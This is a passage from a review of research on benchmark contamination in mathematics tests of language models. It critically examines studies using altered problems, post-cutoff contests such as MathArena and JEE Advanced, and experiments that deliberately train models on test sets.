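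The results in *VAR-MATH* suggest the opposite. Yao and colleagues changed the numbers in the problems, so a recalled answer was usually wrong. Under the averaged scoring, their four strongest models all lost more points on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024. For example, o4-mini-high lost 6.4 points on the 2025 exam and 2.8 on the 2024 exam. If contamination were the main cause, the drops should have been larger on the older exam. However, the new numbers may have made the 2025 problems harder, and each exam has only 30 problems, so neither pattern is reliable.

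Contamination is a more plausible explanation for one weaker model's drop in score. Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 36.9% to 22.7% when Yao and colleagues changed the numbers in problems from the 2023 AMC. Wu and colleagues found that the model could complete the text of many AMC problems.

Newer models seem to cope well with changes to the text alone. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) alters the text of AIME problems by fixed rules that leave the mathematics unchanged. Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) report in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* that it found the best models largely resilient.

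### University competition problems

*Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati, Miranda and colleagues, 2025) contains 522 problems from the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in North America, and programs that vary 100 of them. One problem is to count the points on a grid, with coordinates from 0 to 2011, that can't be the end of a spiral. The answer is 10,053. The new version changes 2011 to 4680, and the answer becomes 23,398. For a grid that runs to $N$, the answer is $5N - 2$, so the larger number adds almost no work.

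On these 100 problems, o1-preview's score fell from 51% to 43%, GPT-4o's from 30% to 22%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 28% to 27%. Of the 21 models in the full results, 18 did worse on the variations. The paper's abstract gives o1-preview's drop as 19.6 points, or 46.8% in relative terms, but its results show a drop of 8 points, or about 16%. The scores on the variations are averages over five runs, each using new variations of the same 100 problems. Averaging reduces the effect of random differences between runs, but it doesn't show whether another 100 problems would give the same result.

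Only 37 of the 100 variations changed the constants. The other 63 changed variable names and some of the wording, so a memorized answer would still be right. Without separate scores for the two groups, it isn't clear whether the models lost points because the answers had changed or because the problems looked unfamiliar.

Gulati and colleagues also tested whether the variations could reveal a known leak by fine-tuning a model on the original problems. Its score rose from 23% to 80% on the originals and from 12% to 33% on the variations. The gap between the two scores widened from 11 to 47 percentage points, which revealed the leak. But the gap understated the effect of the training, because training on the originals also improved the model's score on the variations.

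Hao and colleagues altered all 1,051 Putnam problems from 1938 to 2024 and tested two kinds of change separately. Renaming the variables lowered scores slightly. Changing the setting while keeping the general plan of the proof lowered them more. OpenAI's o3 fell from 51.5% to 38.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 78.4% to 63.5%. They criticise MATH-Perturb for mixing difficulty with the type of change, but their own method doesn't fully avoid this. In one problem, about the best proportions for a buoy made of two cones, the original answer is $\frac{2}{5}\sqrt{5}$. The new version has one cone and follows the same plan, but its last step is harder because it involves solving a cubic equation, whose solution is about 1.552.

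Putnam problems are far harder than GSM8K's, yet altering them lowered GPT-4o's score by more. The last column shows the rate of recall that would explain each drop ($x$ in the earlier formula):

| Comparison for GPT-4o | Old problems | New or altered problems | Drop in points | Implied $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K and GSM1k | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | 3% |
| MATH level 5, simple perturbation | 67.0% | 62.0% | 5.0 | 13% |
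| Putnam-AXIOM and its variations | 30% | 22% | 8 | 10% |

Each estimate of $x$ is uncertain, and some of the altered problems may have been slightly harder than the originals. Still, GPT-4o's implied recall rate shows no sign of falling as the tests get harder, which it should do if difficulty protected a benchmark from contamination.

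## Problems published before and after a model was trained

Editing an old problem may make it harder, and tests with altered AIME problems have produced conflicting evidence about contamination. Annual contests supply new, unedited problems. A model whose training data end in December 2024 may have seen a contest's 2024 problems but not its 2025 problems. If the two sets would be equally hard for the model had it seen neither, the drop in its score from 2024 to 2025 equals the inflation in its 2024 score, as with GSM1k.

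Contest exams vary in difficulty from year to year. Problems published after a model was trained must be new in substance, because organisers can reuse an idea that has been online for years.

### How MathArena adjusts for difficulty

*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models on mathematics contests within hours or days of the event. It tested over 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions in 2025. Each model answered every problem four times, and its score is the average.

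One test for contamination compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 papers of two American high-school contests, the AIME and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), using contestants' results to adjust for difficulty. Suppose the top 5% of contestants scored at least 60% in 2025 and at least 66% in 2024. A model that scored 60% on the 2025 paper should then get about 66% on the 2024 one. If it gets 80%, the extra 14 points may be due to contamination.

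Many models were 10 to 20 points above the line on AIME 2024. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview was about 40 points above it. The differences were much smaller on HMMT.

QwQ-32B-Preview scored 33.3% on AIME 2025. If the human line predicted about the same score for 2024, the model must have recalled answers to about 60% of the 2024 problems it couldn't otherwise solve. That share is far higher than the GSM1k results implied for any model. It is also consistent with Wu and colleagues' finding that another Alibaba model had memorized some AIME 2024 problems.

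The human line adjusts for difficulty better than most studies of this kind do, but an exam can be harder for models without being harder for people. On average, the models in *MathArena* solved 68.6% of number theory problems and 48.8% of combinatorics problems. If the 2025 AIME had three more combinatorics problems and three fewer number theory problems than the 2024 exam, a typical model would lose about 2 points. A change in topics alone is therefore unlikely to explain a gap of 10 to 20 points.

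Chance is a bigger problem, because each AIME has only 30 problems. Balunovic and colleagues give a margin of about 9 points either way for a model that scores 50%, which treats its 120 answers, four per problem, as independent. But attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, and if they always did, the margin would be 18 points. The margin for the gap between a model's scores on two exams is between 13 and 25 points, so a single model could be 10 or even 20 points above the line by luck.

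Many models were above the line, but this adds only limited evidence of contamination because they all answered the same 60 problems. If the 2025 problems happened to suit models badly, all the models would appear contaminated. That can't explain why QwQ-32B-Preview was far above other models that had answered the same problems.

Some of the gap may also come from developers choosing the version of a model that does best on AIME 2024, a popular benchmark. Balunovic and colleagues count this as an indirect form of contamination, although it doesn't require a leak of the test problems.

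### Is HMMT cleaner because it is harder?

The following models all came out before the 2025 contests, so they can't have trained on the papers.

| Model | AIME 2025 | HMMT February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.7% | 5.8% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 33.3% | 18.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.0% | 41.7% |
| o1 (medium effort) | 81.7% | 48.3% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 86.7% | 67.5% |
| Top 1% of contestants | 84.4% | 66.8% |

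HMMT was harder for these models, so recalling answers could have raised their scores more. If o1 had recalled the answers to half the problems it couldn't solve, it would have gained about 9 points on an AIME as hard as the 2025 one and 26 points on a similar HMMT. The same rate of recall should have put models further above the human line on HMMT than on AIME. They were closer to the line on HMMT, so the rate of recall must have been much lower there.

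This is the best evidence so far that a harder test can also be less contaminated. But Balunovic and colleagues suggest that HMMT is less contaminated because it is less prominent, and so less likely to be in training data. Fewer developers would also use it to choose between versions of a model. Balunovic and colleagues expect problems from the shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad, which are both very hard and very well known, to be heavily contaminated. Because the two contests differ in both fame and difficulty, comparing them can't separate the effects of each, but fame is more directly connected to the number of copies online.

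The table also shows how much scores can differ because of skill. Neither GPT-4o nor o3-mini was trained on AIME 2025, yet their scores on it differ by 75 points. The exam's newness doesn't explain GPT-4o's low score, since o3-mini did better than all but the best contestants.

### Old problems in new exams

Even the 2025 competition problems weren't entirely new. Balunovic and colleagues used OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web, and found similar versions of 8 AIME 2025 problems and 1 HMMT problem. The first AIME problem matched a Quora question asking for the bases $b$ in which $b+7$ divides $9b+7$. Since $9b + 7 = 9(b+7) - 56$, the solver only needs to check the divisors of 56.

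Eight problems out of 30 could add up to 27 points to a score. Balunovic and colleagues say that most of these problems were easy and didn't affect the overall results. That is plausible for strong models, which could gain little on easy problems. A weaker model could have gained more, but GPT-4o's total score was equivalent to only about three and a half problems, so it can't have recalled the answers to all eight.

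Earlier AIME exams probably contain recycled ideas too. If so, recycling raises both years' scores, and the comparison measures only the extra exposure from publishing the exam itself.

### JEE Advanced from 2019 to 2025

JEEBench stops at the 2023 exam, but *mmJEE-Eval* (Mukherjee and Ghosh, 2025) contains 1,460 JEE Advanced questions from 2019 to 2025. The models received the questions as images, including questions with diagrams, which JEEBench leaves out. The 2025 exam took place in May, after the stated training cutoffs of the models below.

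| Model | Stated cutoff | 2019–2024 | 2025 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | August 2024 | 52.0% | 43.8% | −8.1 |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | 84.8% | 79.5% | −5.3 |
| o3 | June 2024 | 77.4% | 72.7% | −4.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2025 | 81.7% | 77.4% | −4.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | 82.4% | 80.5% | −1.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | 29.5% | 30.6% | +1.1 |
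| Random guessing | | 8.2% | 9.3% | +1.1 |

Mukherjee and Ghosh consider the effect of contamination modest, but infer from the drops that leading closed models depend more on memorized papers than open models do. They say open models gained on the 2025 questions. However, Llama 4 Maverick, an open model, had the largest drop. GPT-5 had less room to gain from a leak, which complicates the comparison. GPT-5's implied $x$ is about 26%, compared with 14% for Maverick.

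Neither figure is reliable. The 2025 set has 190 questions, but this counts the English and Hindi versions separately, so there are only about 95 different questions. If a model that scores about 80% tends to get both versions of a question right or both wrong, chance could move the gap between the two periods by 8 or 9 points. None of the drops in the table is clearly larger than chance could produce.

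The comparison also doesn't adjust for difficulty. In 2025 a larger share of questions had a single correct option and a smaller share had several, which made guessing slightly easier and could account for gains as small as Gemma's. The candidates' marks would allow an adjustment like MathArena's. In 2025 the qualifying mark was 74 out of 360 and the top candidate scored 332. Comparing these with the marks from earlier years would show whether the paper was harder for people.

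The results combine physics, chemistry and mathematics, and only a third of the 2025 questions are mathematics. Scores on older JEE papers may be somewhat inflated, but these results can't confirm that for JEEBench's mathematics questions. GPT-5 solved almost four-fifths of an exam held eight months after its stated cutoff, so strong models can't merely be reproducing memorized answers from old papers.

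### A monthly series from a mathematics forum

More questions would reduce the role of chance. Mahdavi, Li and colleagues built LiveAoPSBench from dated posts on the Art of Problem Solving forum (*Leveraging Online Olympiad-Level Math Problems for LLMs Training and Contamination-Resistant Evaluation*, 2025). They tested models on 5,216 questions posted in 2023 and 3,863 posted between January and August 2024.

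The paper reports that accuracy declined by 2.4% to 23.6% over 18 months, and suggests that exposure during training may explain the better results on older questions. These percentages must be relative, because no model's best and worst months differed by as much as 23.6 points. All 18 models had lower average accuracy in 2024 than in 2023, but only by 0.8 to 3.0 points.

A change in difficulty could easily produce a drop of that size. These are the monthly scores of two models, in per cent:

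| Model | 2023 average | Jan 2024 | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 15.4 | 14.0 | 17.1 | 15.3 | 15.7 | 10.4 | 10.5 | 13.5 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | 42.0 | 40.5 | 41.6 | 45.1 | 40.2 | 38.0 | 40.5 | 42.4 | 33.2 |

DeepSeek-Math came out in February 2024, so it can't have trained on questions posted in March or April. It scored as well on those questions as on the 2023 ones, and its score fell only on the questions from May. If exposure had inflated its 2023 score, its score should have fallen on the first questions posted after its training data ended. The May questions were probably harder.

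Qwen2.5-Math came out in September 2024, after all these questions had appeared, yet its score fell 12 points from the March questions to the August ones. Its score fell only 1.5 points from one year's questions to the next, and August alone accounts for about half of that drop. The August questions may have been too recent for its training data, but DeepSeek-Math also did worst on them, and every question since March had been new to that model.

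A problem posted on a forum may be older than the post. Mahdavi and colleagues searched forum questions for runs of ten words that also appear in Numina, a large training set released in July 2024. The share of questions with a match fell from 13.2% for those posted in early 2023 to 6.9% for those posted between May and August 2024. Newer questions were therefore less exposed, but 6.9% is still high for questions posted so close to Numina's release. This is probably because people repost old problems, though some matches may be stock phrases.

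### Questions generated from dated papers

Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026), in *Test of Time*, challenge the inference from dates itself. They collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted on the preprint site arXiv between May 2023 and June 2025. They used OpenAI's o4-mini to turn theorems from some of these papers into 1,643 questions, each with a single answer that takes more than five steps to reach. They then tested eight models with stated cutoffs between October 2023 and January 2025.

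One question concerns a sequence that only rises or only falls and stays between $-K$ and $K$. The problem is to find how far along the sequence one must look to be sure of finding a stretch, of a length given by a function $g$, in which all terms differ by less than $\varepsilon$. Any other stretch uses up at least $\varepsilon$ of the range $2K$, so at most $2K/\varepsilon$ stretches in a row can fail. With $K = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and stretches of 10 steps, at most four can fail, and the bound is 40. A model could work this out without having seen the paper.

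Scores were on average 2.19 points higher on questions from papers posted after each model's cutoff than on questions from earlier papers, with a 95% interval from 0.61 to 3.78. They should have been lower if having the papers in the training data had helped. The interval is probably too narrow, because it treats 16 results, one for each model in each subject, as independent, although the models answered the same questions. Most of the increase came from physics, where the average was 3.6 points, compared with about 0.8 for mathematics.

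Less exposure shouldn't improve a score, so something else must have changed. Zhang, Dev and colleagues suggest that as the number of arXiv papers grows, more of them may be trivial, which would make later questions easier. If so, the easier questions could have hidden a small drop in scores from reduced exposure.

They also made fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of the same kind of papers. One abstract introduces "the [blank] Schur process", and the missing word is "symplectic". Scores were mostly lower on papers published after the cutoff. When a language model judged the answers, three models dropped 0.7 to 2.3 points on 400 papers from the new collection, and three others dropped 3.5 to 5.3 points on papers from an earlier benchmark called RealMath. The drops on the new collection could be due to chance. But scores fell in 17 of the 18 comparisons across both sets and three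 scoring methods.

To see whether the models were drawing on the papers, the team used OLMo 2 7B, a model whose training data are public. They chose 40 papers that they knew were in the data and estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced its answers. For the fill-in-the-blank questions, the source paper came first 77.5% of the time. For the generated questions it came first only 17.5% of the time, even though the model had trained on all 40 papers. (A blank in a copied abstract leaves the rest of the abstract in the question, which may make the source easier to find by this method.)

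### What a missing drop can and can't show

The papers were published before some models' cutoffs and after others', but the generated questions were new to every model. o4-mini came out in April 2025, so it must have written all the questions after the eight cutoffs. Even if a model had read a theorem in training, it can't have memorized the question about it. In the earlier formula, $x$ could therefore be close to zero on both sides of the cutoff, in which case no drop should appear.

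For this reason, the result doesn't refute comparisons like MathArena's. AIME problems go online word for word with their answers, so a model tested on AIME 2024 may have trained on the exact text. But the result does show that a benchmark's scores can stay level across a cutoff even when its source material is in the training data. Zhang, Dev and colleagues state that the lack of a drop doesn't rule out contamination.

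The same team had drawn a bolder conclusion from the same 1,643 questions a year earlier. *Beyond Memorization* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) argued that the questions resist contamination because they require several steps of reasoning, which memory can't replace. That would support using harder tests. But the generated questions both require more reasoning than the blanks and have new wording, so the comparison can't show which difference removed the drop.

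*Test of Time* describes an experiment that changed only the wording of problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming-contest benchmark. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done clearly worse on LiveCodeBench problems published after their training cutoffs. When o4-mini rewrote 400 of the problems so that the same solutions still worked, this decline largely disappeared. If the rewriting had only made the problems harder, scores should have fallen on old and new problems alike, and the gap between them should have remained. The original decline therefore probably came from the models' familiarity with the text of the older problems, an advantage that rewording removed without requiring different reasoning.

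Rewording questions doesn't always remove the drop in scores after a model's training cutoff. In a similar test with questions about dated events from Wikipedia, GPT-4o-mini did 7.6 points worse on events after its cutoff with the original wording, and still did 5 points worse when the questions were reworded. Those questions test knowledge of events, and a model can't work out what happened after its training. School algebra doesn't change, so a post-cutoff drop on a mathematics test is easier to interpret.

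A large drop in a model's score on problems published after its training is good evidence that it had seen the earlier problems, if the problems are used verbatim and the later ones are no harder. Similar scores on both sets are weak evidence that the test is uncontaminated, particularly when someone has rewritten the problems or the model already scores near the maximum.

### How long a new contest stays new

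How long a contest stays new to released models depends on how long after their training cutoffs they come out. By the dates Mukherjee and Ghosh list, the gap between stated cutoff and release was about 2 months for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8 for Llama 4, 10 for o3 and 11 for GPT-5. The February 2025 AIME therefore took place after GPT-5's stated cutoff, although the model came out that August. A contest held much more than a year before a model's release probably took place before the model's cutoff, so its problems could be in the training data.

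A model's release date is a safer guide than its stated training cutoff to whether it could have trained on a contest's problems, because developers may use more recent data in the later stages of training. MathArena therefore marks any model released after a contest as a contamination risk. GPT-5 gets this warning for AIME 2025 even though its stated cutoff is before the contest.

Researchers often keep using a contest well beyond this period. *USA* (2026), a September paper on training language agents, uses AIME 2025, which was then 19 months old. It correctly says that the exam can reduce the risk of contamination for models whose cutoff came before the problems were published, but fewer new models meet that condition each month. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), from August, uses AIME 2026 six months after the exam, along with a set of 2025 contest problems called Apex.

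Apex also shows how quickly a hard benchmark can become easier for models. In August 2025, the MathArena team selected 12 contest problems that four leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had each failed on all four attempts. By May 2026, the best score had reached 80%, according to the team's report *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026). The problems had been public for at least nine months by then, so exposure to them could explain some of the gain. Also, because the team chose problems that those models had failed, it may have included a few that they could have solved on another attempt.

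But most of the gain probably came from skill, because models improved just as much on exams they couldn't have seen. On the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for full proofs, the best model released before the exam scored just under 5%. GPT-5.4, released in the same month as the March 2026 exam, scored 95% on it. The olympiad has only six problems and may have been easier in 2026, but that can't plausibly account for a 90-point rise.

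Models can now score highly even on new tests. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored 97% on both AIME 2026 and HMMT February 2026. In 2025, Balunovic and colleagues predicted that contests with short answers might become saturated as early as 2026. Such exams now do little to distinguish the best models from one another, even if nobody has trained on them.

To limit contamination, MathArena keeps replacing its problems. Of the contests in its first paper, it still actively maintains only Project Euler, a website that adds new mathematical problems every week and requires programming to solve them. Keeping a benchmark current takes continued work. Mahdavi and colleagues designed LiveAoPSBench to update automatically and extended it to cover all of 2024, but Balunovic and colleagues noted in 2025 that it had no problems from 2025.

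MathArena has also added ArXivMath. A language model writes its questions from the abstracts of new papers, and a member of the team checks them. The version in *Beyond Benchmarks* has 103 questions from January to April 2026, and new versions follow monthly. GPT-5.5 scored 74% on it. The team doesn't let models search the web during this test, because the answers are in papers that anyone can read.

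## Models trained on test problems on purpose

Comparing a model's scores on old and new contests leaves it uncertain whether the model trained on the older problems and whether the newer ones are equally hard. Researchers can remove both doubts by training one model on data that include the test problems and another on data that don't, then giving both the same test. They know how often each problem appeared in training, and both models face the same problems, so any gap in scores beyond chance must come from training on the test problems.

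Experiments that deliberately train a model on test problems give the clearest causal evidence about contamination. But this training also gives the model practice, and practice on other problems might have raised its score too. To separate recall from practice, an experiment needs to compare this model with one that had about as much practice on similar problems that aren't in the test, and not every experiment does.

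### Up to 3,162 copies of MATH

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters from scratch on educational web pages. They mixed in up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 problems, along with the solutions. The copies replaced some of the web pages, so models of the same size trained on the same amount of text.

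That amount was 20 tokens per parameter, and one copy of the test set is about 1.4 million tokens. The same number of copies therefore took up very different shares of a small and a large model's training data:

| Copies | Share for the 34M model | Share for the 344M model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 21% | 2% |
| 316 | 65% | 6% |
| 1,000 | doesn't fit | 20% |
| 3,162 | doesn't fit | 64% |

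With up to 10 copies, the models scored about as badly as with none. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped almost to the maximum. The team trained only one model per setting, and the nearest other settings were 32 and 316 copies, so 100 is a rough estimate of where the jump occurs.

A model of this size that hasn't been trained on the test problems solves almost none of MATH. In the earlier formula, $s$ is therefore close to zero, and the contaminated model's score is almost entirely recall.

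The leak affected how well the models predicted the test's text long before it affected their scores. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to the models' average loss per token (the logarithm of perplexity) to estimate the lowest loss possible with unlimited computing power. This floor was 3.594 (a perplexity of about 36) without a leak and 0.0347 (about 1.04) with 316 copies of the test. Even with a single copy, almost all the models had a lower loss than the floor without a leak.

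The clean floor is extrapolated from five small models, so it is weak evidence of what a large clean model could do. But the result shows that a leak can be clearly detectable in a model's probabilities without raising its score.

The team also found a bug in a widely used scoring program, which marked only about 70% of MATH's own reference solutions as correct. A model that had memorized the whole test would have appeared to fail nearly a third of it. The developers have since fixed the program.

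### How length and temperature affect recall

A MATH solution ends with the answer, so a model that relies on memory has to reproduce the solution token by token to reach it. The chance of an error somewhere grows with the number of tokens, as it does with the number of steps in a calculation. If the model has a 99% chance of getting each token right, it will reproduce a 100-token solution 37% of the time, but a 400-token solution only 2% of the time.

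In practice the chance isn't constant. Later tokens are usually easier to predict, because the model has more of the solution to go on. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the loss at token $t$ as

$$L_t \approx E + A\,t^{-\alpha}$$

Here $E$ is the loss that remains however far into the solution the model gets, and $\alpha$ controls how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks. Adding up the losses gives the chance of reproducing a whole solution of $T$ tokens:

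$$P(T) \approx \exp\left(-E(T-1) - \frac{A}{1-\alpha}\left(T^{1-\alpha}-1\right)\right)$$

The values below are made up to show how the formula behaves:

| Values | 100 tokens | 400 tokens | 1,600 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| $E = 0.01$, $A = 0$ | 37% | 2% | almost 0% |
| $E = 0$, $A = 0.1$, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 17% | 2% | 0.04% |
| $E = 0$, $A = 0.1$, $\alpha = 1.5$ | 84% | 83% | 82% |

In the first row, the model makes mistakes at a constant rate throughout a solution, so long solutions fail. In the second, mistakes become rarer as the solution goes on, but too slowly for a long solution to succeed. In the third, they become rare so quickly that a model that gets through the opening almost always reaches the end. Training on more copies of the test problems pushes a model towards the third case, which the paper calls deterministic lock-in.

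These chances apply when a model samples at a temperature of 1, meaning it picks each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns. A lower temperature makes it pick the most likely token more often, and at 0 it always picks that token.

If a model favors the right token over a single wrong one by 99 to 1 at every step, it reproduces a 400-token solution 2% of the time at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds rise to 99 squared, or 9,801 to 1, and it reproduces the same solution 96% of the time. At 1.5, the odds fall to about 21 to 1, and it reproduces even a 100-token solution only about 1% of the time. At 0, it reproduces a solution of any length, as long as the right token is always the most likely.

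The experiment produced the same pattern. When a model had trained on many copies and the temperature was low, solution length had almost no effect on its score. With fewer copies or a higher temperature, it did worse on problems with longer solutions. (The paper's text and one of its captions disagree about the exact shape of the decline.)

When the largest model was trained on 316 copies of the test problems, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut its accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens. With 1,000 copies, the same change cut scores by a factor of up to 40, back to the level of clean models.

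Schaeffer and colleagues call high-temperature sampling a "truth serum" for this reason, but that seems premature. Their clean models scored near zero, so their scores could hardly fall, whereas randomness can also lower the score of a capable model that solves the problems without having memorized them. Even in this experiment, models trained on 10 or fewer copies of the test problems lost about half of their tiny scores at a temperature of 1. A large drop at a high temperature would be a reason to suspect a leak, but not proof of one.

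### A long solution isn't a hard problem

The length of a problem's solution doesn't reliably show how hard the problem is. The farmer problem in JEEBench needs calculus but takes only two lines, while adding up a long shopping bill takes many lines of simple arithmetic. Schaeffer and colleagues sorted problems by solution length rather than by MATH's five difficulty levels, so their results don't show whether the harder problems were harder to memorize.

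They leave open whether a harder benchmark such as the AIME would need more copies for the same gain in score. Their hypothesis, which nobody has tested, is that contamination raises scores less on problems that are more compressible, meaning that a shorter description can capture them. If hard problems have less predictable solutions, they are less compressible, and the hypothesis implies that contamination raises scores on them more.

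Long solutions also protect a benchmark only if the model has to reproduce them. They don't help if the model has linked the question directly to a short answer, as in the tests by Lan and colleagues. Even if whole proofs are graded, a model that has seen a long proof enough times could still recite it at a low sampling temperature.

### Rewording stops small models but not larger ones

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested their models on two altered versions of MATH, one with new wording and one with new numbers. The gains disappeared, and even with 316 copies, the most they tested here, no model solved more than 2 of the 5,000 altered problems. The models had memorized text without learning any usable mathematics from it.

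More capable models behave differently. The model that Gulati and colleagues fine-tuned on Putnam problems, for instance, also improved on variations of them.

Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*. They first fine-tuned three models on general instructions and 660 of GSM8K's training problems, which gave them clean models with some practice on similar problems. They then trained each one further on the same instructions and 660 problems from GSM8K's test set, leaving the other 659 test problems unseen. In a second version, they reworded the leaked questions but kept the numbers and original solutions. All the models then answered each question in the original test 50 times.

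The team measured how far each question's chance of being solved moved from its value for the clean model, giving easy and hard questions similar weight:

| Model | Leak with original wording | Leak with new wording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 33 points | 25 points |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 31 points | 22 points |
| Pythia-12B | 21 points | 19 points |

The reworded leak had 70% to 90% of the effect of the exact one. This measure counts both rises and falls, and chance alone adds a few points, so the true ratio may be somewhat lower. Still, these models could evidently connect a reworded question with a solution they had trained on.

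### Recall and practice on GSM8K

Across all 1,319 test questions, the exact leak raised Llama-2-7B's average chance of solving a question from about 22% to about 54%. If the whole rise came from the leaked half, the model's score on those questions rose from about 22% to 87%. But the leaked model also had an extra round of training, which may have helped it on the other half too. Comparing its accuracy on the two halves would show how much the leak itself helped, because the same model answered both, but Hou and colleagues don't report those figures.

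On leaked questions, the model's 50 attempts mostly followed the same path as its most likely answer, while on unleaked questions they took many different paths. This resembles the lock-in in the MATH experiment, where the largest model had one-twentieth as many parameters.

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *DCR*, make it possible to compare a leak with practice at larger sizes. They continued the training of nine models, in one version with GSM8K's roughly 7,500 training problems and in another with its test problems and answers. These are some of the GSM8K scores, in per cent:

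| Model | Before | After training problems | After test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructLM-1.3B | 4.9 | 13.7 | 12.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 50.7 | 61.5 | 60.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.5 | 73.6 | 77.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.3 | 78.3 | 80.1 |

The 72-billion-parameter model gained 16 points after training on the test problems, but it gained 14 points after training on problems that weren't in the test. Comparing only the first and last columns therefore overstates the effect of the leak. The two smaller models scored slightly higher after training on the training problems than after training on the test problems, probably because there were nearly six times as many training problems.

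Some of the gain may have come from the Qwen models learning to give answers in the form the scoring program expected, rather than from mathematical practice. A score of 64.3% is surprisingly low for a model with 72 billion parameters, considering that Llama 3 8B Instruct got 75.2% in the GSM1k study. The Qwen models' original training data may also have included GSM8K, but those data aren't public.

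### Leaking one version of a problem

If a benchmark has several versions of each problem, researchers can also detect recall by training a model on one version and testing it on all of them. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *UGMathBench*, which has 5,062 undergraduate problems, each in three versions with different numbers. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on part of one version, mixed with other mathematics problems.

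They then measured the gap between the model's average accuracy and the share of problems it solved in all three versions. If the model recalls only the leaked version, its average will rise but that share will not, so the gap should widen.

| Share of one version leaked | Gap in points |
|---|---|
| 5% | 3.43 |
| 10% | 3.80 |
| 15% | 4.50 |
| 20% | 4.64 |

The gap widened by only 1.2 points. Raising the leaked share from 5% to 20% exposes another 15% of the problems in one of the three versions, so perfect recall of that version alone could have widened the gap by up to 5 points. The model may have recalled only some of the leaked problems, or learned methods that also worked on the other versions.

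The results don't show which of these is right, because *UGMathBench* reports no accuracies for this experiment and includes no comparison model trained without leaked problems. Practice alone could also widen the gap. If a weak and inconsistent model improves from a 10% to a 15% chance of solving each version, its average accuracy rises by 5 points, but its chance of solving all three hardly changes.

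### The same leak on easier and harder contests

None of these experiments compares an easy test with a hard one when models have had the same exposure to both. The closest is by Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*. While training two models to reason at length, they added half the problems from each of six benchmarks to the training data, including AMC 2023 and the harder AIME 2024 and 2025. A stronger model, QwQ-32B, wrote the solutions to these problems. The clean models used for comparison were trained only on other problems.

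The scores below appear to cover both the leaked and the unleaked half of each contest. The implied $x$ is again the recall rate that would explain the whole gain.

| Model | Result | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Clean | 63.2% | 23.5% | 24.8% |
| | Leaked | 74.9% | 32.7% | 31.6% |
| | Implied $x$ | 32% | 12% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Clean | 56.9% | 18.3% | 16.7% |
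| | Leaked | 66.7% | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| | Implied $x$ | 23% | 10% | 12% |

Both models seem to have recalled answers to the easier contest at two to three times the rate for the harder one. This is some evidence that hard problems are harder to memorize, even when models train on the same number of copies. The reason may be that the harder problems had longer solutions, though the study doesn't test that.

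The AIME, the harder contest, wasn't much better protected than the AMC. The leak added 7 to 10 points on the AIME and 10 to 12 on the AMC. Recall was lower on the AIME, but the models had about twice as much room to improve there, which made up for most of the difference.

The AMC set has only 40 problems and each AIME has only 30, so a gain of 10 points means solving three or four more problems. Wang and colleagues averaged ten attempts at each problem, which reduces the effect of chance on individual answers but not the effect of which problems they happened to leak.

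The clean Qwen model trained on 10,000 examples. The leaked model trained on the same 10,000 plus three copies of each leaked problem, which added 1,866 examples. Some of its gain may therefore come from the extra training on QwQ-32B's solutions. A few of those solutions were wrong, because the team used a wrong one whenever QwQ-32B failed all 64 attempts at a problem. These errors can't explain much of the difference between the contests, since QwQ-32B solved every AMC problem and 28 of the 30 problems on each AIME.

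The "clean" Qwen model may also have been contaminated. Wu and colleagues found that a related Qwen2.5 model could complete the text of many AMC and AIME 2024 problems. Llama 3.1 8B completed none of them, so its rows are more reliable.

In a second experiment, the team took models that could already reason at length and trained them only on the leaked halves. OpenThinker3-7B rose from 21.7% to 33.3% on AIME 2025, but only from 29.2% to 30.5% on AIME 2024, which should be about as hard, and from 77.5% to 78.7% on the easier AMC 2023. Difficulty may therefore not explain why the leak raised the AIME 2025 score so much more than the AMC score. The 12-point gain on AIME 2025 amounts to three and a half problems, and this experiment had no comparison model that received the same amount of training on other problems.

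After this training, two of the models the team examined became more confident in their answers to both leaked and unleaked olympiad problems, by about the same amount. They had probably learned something that carried over to similar problems, rather than just memorizing the leaked ones.

### Why 100 copies isn't a threshold for frontier models

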